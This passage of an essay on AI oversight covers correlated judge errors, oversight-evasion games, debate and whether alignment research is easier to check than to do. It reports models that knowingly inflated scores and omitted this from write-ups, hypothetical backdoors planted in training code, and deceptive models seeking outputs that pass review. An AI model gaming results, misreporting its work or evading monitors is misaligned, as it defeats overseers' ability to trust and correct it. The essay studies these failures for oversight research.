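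They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between them.

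Choosing a critic from another family reduces this problem less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average within model families in one of the study's tests, both accept 9.8% of the false claims. At 0.26, the average across families, both accept 8.2%. Halving each judge's error rate to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the figure to 4.2%. Across 15 open models, the study found that both judges accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different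 families. This small advantage disappeared with a second way of reading the models' judgments. A developer should therefore not choose a much less accurate critic just because it comes from another family.

An overseer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two judges a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test misses cases where both judges confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are common in judges that have learned to be consistent.

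### As the overseen model pulls ahead

Earlier experiments found that a verifier adds less as the generator gets stronger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one player tries to get past an overseer. They measured general capability by Elo, the chess rating system, with ratings based on people's votes between chatbots. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to win about ten out of eleven votes between them.

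| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The debate result looks much better than the others partly because a judge guessing at random would score 50%. The figures also allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps with the best overall chance of success.

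The percentages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to the results of now-old models playing simple games. The differences between the games may be more informative. Stronger models were better judges of debates but not more successful debaters, so progress favoured the overseer. In Backdoor Code, progress favoured the attacker, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, though those backdoors were no harder to notice.

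Formal checks may stay more accurate when the critic is much weaker than the model it judges. In *FormalJudge* (2026), models with 7 to 72 billion parameters looked for deception in the records of agents built on models of the same sizes. The judges' accuracy fell as the agents got larger, but with formal verification it stayed above 90% for agents of every size. This can work only where someone can state formally what the agent should have done.

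### Debate as a way to ask smaller questions

In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to find the other's mistakes and show the judge where they are.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all of its 100 requirements, but one speaker is due in two rooms at once. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a similar example. A judge who checks one requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the conflict, and needs about 300 random checks for a 95% chance. In a debate, the opponent names the speaker and the two rooms, and the judge only has to look up two entries. Debate doesn't help if the debaters never narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check, or if both miss the same conflict. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might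 cooperate to deceive the judge.

Experiments have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which the judge hears a single expert argue for one answer, gave no such improvement. Weaker models gained much less from debate in most settings and sometimes became less accurate, and adding more of them as judges didn't help significantly. Comparisons with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is, because a consultant may have to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out.

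Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers used a judge's verdicts to reward a stronger model. When they weakened the judge, its verdicts remained more reliable if an opponent replied to each answer, and more reliable still if the model could then respond. With both the reply and the response, the trained model became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and only the opponent's reply. The model's response made no difference to the normal judge.

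### Mistakes selected to pass

A critic's accuracy on ordinary mistakes may not carry over to answers that someone has selected because the critic approved of them. Suppose a model's wrong answers are of two kinds:

| Kind of mistake | Share of all wrong answers | Critic accepts | Share of accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 95% | 2% | 30% |
| Subtle | 5% | 90% | 70% |

In an ordinary test, this critic accepts only 6.4% of wrong answers. But most of those it accepts are subtle, and if it judged them again from scratch, it would accept about 64% of them. If $\alpha$ is the chance that the critic accepts a particular wrong answer, selection changes the mix of wrong answers it sees, which raises its average error rate on them from $\mathbb{E}[\alpha]$ to $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]/\mathbb{E}[\alpha]$, even though the critic itself is the same.

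Training a model on the critic's approval has a similar effect to selection, as Wen and colleagues found with human judges. It can go further, because the model may develop mistakes that did not appear in the original test. A model trying to get bad work past a critic could also look for the critic's weak points.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that developers should test a verifier on its own generator's mistakes rather than on artificial mistakes or those of other models. They will still need another way to find out which answers are wrong.

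Zhang and colleagues look for checks that limit false acceptance whatever the stronger model does. One example is checking randomly chosen requirements of a fixed schedule. A schedule that breaks one of its 100 requirements has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 random checks, as long as the judge carries them out correctly. But more checks also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Over 300 checks, a person who misreads one entry in a thousand would wrongly reject a sound schedule about a quarter of the time.

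## Whether alignment research is easier to check than to do

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers hope to have AI models do most of this research, while people judge it with help from other models. This can work only if people can recognise good alignment research that they couldn't have produced themselves, or couldn't have produced in time.

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, defended this plan in December 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that people only had to build a model that could make more progress on alignment than they could, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. The model wouldn't need to be fully trustworthy, because researchers would throw out any work they couldn't rigorously evaluate. But they would have to examine its work unusually closely, because the results would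 shape the next generation of AI systems and a model could use that influence to gain power.

### Leike's case for checking

Leike's main reason for optimism is that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Most computer scientists believe this of the problems in NP. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they can't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they can't build. Employers spend much less time assessing work than their staff spend doing it, and promotions would be random if those assessments were uninformative.

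His closest example to alignment research is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. It concludes from the same kind of experiment that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

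Both figures fit if each committee accepts about 23 papers in 100. The committees then agree on 11 or 12 acceptances and about 65 rejections, or about 77 papers in total. Two committees that picked 23 papers at random would agree on about 65, since both would reject most papers. The real committees were therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This suggests that reviewers share some standards and can apply them with little effort, but it doesn't show that the papers they accept are right. Leike claims only that it is easier to judge whether a paper should get into NeurIPS than to write one that does.

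He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, a human researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find its own solution. This is a good argument that people can judge some alignment research. But the work they judge mostly comes from colleagues who aren't trying to fool them, and a misaligned model might try to.

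Leike says openly that his examples don't prove the principle for alignment research, and he gives some where it fails. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements without a laboratory, so bad ones flood the market. He is also unsure about two cases that matter for alignment:

- **Deliberate deception.** A model that writes training code could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off, just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know that this was possible would miss it.
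- **Code that nobody dares to run.** Programmers usually find out whether code works by running it. If the code might attack the computer, they have to read it first, and Leike thinks it could be easier to rewrite it from scratch than to find a hidden flaw.

### Programs that halt and chairs that hurt

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks intuitions about checking come from a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if checking them is easier than solving them, we can't infer much about other problems.

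His counterexample is the task of producing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But no method can tell for every program whether it halts. Alan Turing's classic argument shows why:

1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite. If the checker answers "halts", the program loops forever, and if it answers "runs forever", the program stops.
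3. Whatever the checker answers about this program is wrong, so the checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem extends this limit to nearly every question about what programs do. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of it for tools that analyse and check code.

The proof rules out a checker that works on every program, but many individual programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints "hello". Others are extremely hard, such as one that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Until November 2026 nobody knew whether that program would ever halt. Alpöge's proof shows that it won't.

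Wentworth also gives an everyday example in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which contrasts his views with those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He expects that if he researched any one object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find faults he had never noticed. These faults would make his life worse, and he would gladly have paid to have them fixed, but manufacturers have no reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. A chair and desk, for instance, may hold someone's neck at an awkward angle. The person adjusts without thinking, gets a sore neck hours later and doesn't connect it with the furniture.

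Wentworth expects the same from alignment research done by AI. People would get work that looked good to them but was bad in ways they didn't know to look for. He offers the household example as a prediction and doesn't report having researched the objects. One commenter on the post had the opposite experience, mostly finding clever features when learning more about popular products. Wentworth agrees that the claim is testable but says testing it would be expensive.

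### Refusing what one cannot check

Defenders of the plan reply that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If a model submits one that might not halt, the overseer can ask for a simpler one or for a proof that it halts. Cousot and colleagues formalize a similar distinction between finding true statements about a program and checking statements that someone has supplied, which is easier. Alpöge's release shows how much a good submission can help, because it came with a proof that programs could check in minutes.

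Wentworth answers that refusal works only when the overseer has doubts. The dangerous outputs are the ones that look fine, and a deceptive model would search for those. Defenders respond that a second model can search for the flaw and point it out. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that checking whether a suggested bug is real is much easier than finding all the bugs. This is the idea behind the critics and debates in earlier sections. A second model helps with the flaws it finds, but if it finds none, the overseer still can't be sure that there are none.

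The two sides also disagree about how common such undetected flaws are. Wentworth points out that people wouldn't notice them even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is little evidence that they are rare. Defenders suggest looking at fields where the truth eventually becomes known. In software security, someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in. Programmers have held contests to write malicious code that looks innocent, and one defender found the winning tricks fairly easy to recognise once someone had explained them. This is some evidence that people can follow a correct explanation of a flaw, but human programmers devised those tricks, not a model more capable than its reviewers.

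Overseers who refuse work they can't verify will sometimes reject good work. Leike imagines a model that writes code that relies on a certain number being prime, but can't give any evidence that it is. The overseers have to reject the code even if the number is prime, and may have to use much slower code instead. He thinks this is less of a problem for research than for commercial products, because an AI that does alignment research doesn't have to compete in a market.

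Another reply is that checking research can be hard and still be easier than doing it. A refrigerator may have faults that no buyer would find and still be far better than one the buyer could build. Suppose a research project takes a person 1,000 hours, checking a finished one takes 50, and one in ten of a model's projects is sound. The overseers accept every sound project and wrongly accept a tenth of the others. They get one sound project for every 500 hours of checking, half the time they would need to do one themselves. But for every ten sound projects they accept, they also accept nine unsound ones.

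Leike and Wentworth could both accept this example, which shows that delegation can save time even when checking is unreliable. Unreliable checking is acceptable if later experiments will expose the errors, but not if the checked results are the only reason to believe that a powerful system is safe.

Each side accepts part of the other's argument, which narrows the disagreement. Leike grants that deception could make evaluation much harder, and other defenders grant that many tasks are no easier to check than to do. Wentworth thinks there is almost no chance that checking is generally easy, but he grants that some properties of research are easy to check and that handing most alignment work to AI has a real chance of succeeding. They still disagree about whether people can check the properties of research that matter.

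### What makes a task checkable

In 2025 Wei proposed "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easy to verify in this sense if it has five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
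5. The check can rank solutions and not just pass or fail them.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the tests researchers set for it, and nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. This evidence has the same weakness that Wentworth sees in arguments from NP. Tests without those properties rarely become popular, as Wei notes, so the record shows that AI masters checkable tasks but is much weaker evidence about other tasks.

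The properties are still a useful way to compare different kinds of alignment research:

| Property | Experiment with a measured result | Claim about a model's internals | Argument that a method is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes, once people accept the measure | On the test results, less on their meaning | Often none |
| Quick to check | Hours or days of computing | Often, once the test exists | No, experts have to study it |
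| Many checks at once | Yes, with enough computers | Yes for tests, no for interpretations | No, experts are scarce |
| Verdict tracks quality | Only if the measure does | Partly | Nobody knows |
| Solutions can be ranked | Yes | Partly | Rarely |

Some alignment research consists of experiments with a measured result. Suppose a model reports that a new training method halves how often another model hides failed tests from its user. Other researchers can rerun the experiment and compare the numbers, but it is harder to check whether the result means what it seems to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests.

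Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. A typical claim might be that a certain pattern of activity represents the belief that someone is testing the model. If so, suppressing the pattern should make the model behave as it does when it doesn't suspect a test. This is quick to try, and a similar experiment showed that graders' approval of bad proofs depended on the final answer. But a successful test shows only that the pattern affects behaviour. The description of the pattern could still be wrong, because it might instead represent an unusual formatting style that is common in tests. A checker has to think of that alternative before testing for it, which takes some of the skill of an interpretability researcher.

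A model might make a conceptual argument that a training method is safe, for example that it can't teach deception because honest answers will always earn more reward. A reviewer can't check this argument by rerunning an experiment, and each step can be reasonable while the argument overlooks a case where deception earns more. Model graders missed similar omissions even in competition proofs, where experts agree on what a complete proof looks like. In alignment research, Leike says, researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

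If verifier's law is right, models will become good at measured experiments first and at conceptual arguments last. A policy of refusing uncheckable work would also favor the experiments. Delegated research could then grow quickly while leaving out the questions that most need answers. Leike is less worried because most daily alignment work is ordinary machine learning, such as writing code, training models and reading graphs.

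Researchers can plant known flaws in a piece of alignment work, as they did with bugs in code to test CriticGPT, and measure how many a reviewer finds. But someone has to think of the flaws first, so the test gives little evidence about whether reviewers would catch kinds that nobody has imagined.

### Papers written by agents

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents do open-ended research and how well people and models judge it. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data has changed in character. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments, to write its own paper on each. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

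The agents did all the engineering, but both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals that might have revealed changed data. None worked, and it argued that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "proof by example".

These reviewers easily recognised bad research, but they had spent months answering the same questions and took days to review the papers. The study therefore shows that people who can do the work can judge it. Someone overseeing a model that does better research than any person wouldn't have this advantage. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, though the faults they described were serious.

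The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the original authors later criticised, such as hand-picked examples, but mixed them with minor complaints. The model's critiques were much better than its corrections. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without redesigning the research.

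Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign of a generation-verification gap in AI research, but say they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have got both right. A simple test would have been to give the AI reviewer the original authors' papers as well. Another AI reviewer, a public tool from Stanford, did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated five agent-written papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop, but nobody compared their ratings with human decisions, so their accuracy is also unknown.

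Even measured results can take a lot of work to judge. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

Both models struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method does nothing and its scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will still score about 1.5 points above the average. The models' private notes showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that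 the methods did little or came from earlier work.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but 15% after the researchers excluded what didn't count and accounted for slower training. Fable 5's technique achieved no real improvement. Someone who read only the write-ups would have had to guess this. Owen and Bye conclude that people would need to check each of the models' results carefully, which reduces the value of delegating the work.

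The researchers could make these corrections because they had the full records of what the models did. Kirgis and colleagues also read their agents' records and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments in the papers. In five cases a helper model invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which was told to double-check, caught it. An overseer who wants to rely on agents' research should therefore ask for the records along with the paper, and can use models to search the records.

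### A safety argument under review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a conceptual argument of the kind that is hardest to check. It argues that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, and breaks this into eight claims. Three of them are that the models probably aren't concealing strong abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't discovered, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. A critic could refute the last of these by naming a way that Anthropic had overlooked, but failing to name one wouldn't prove it.

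METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

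This resembles a math solution that reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning. The reasoning matters here because limited capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a safety argument. It can't show how many they missed, because a flawed safety argument, unlike a flawed program, may not fail any test before the harm occurs. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had also decided that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

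More access helped only partly. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

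Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers can see METR's verdict but can't check how it follows from the evidence. Cotra thinks the problem starts earlier, because companies don't yet make safety claims in a form that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. An overseer can ask for that form before judging the argument, just as a programmer's overseer can ask for a program that obviously halts. For each claim, the company would say in advance which observation would show it to be false.
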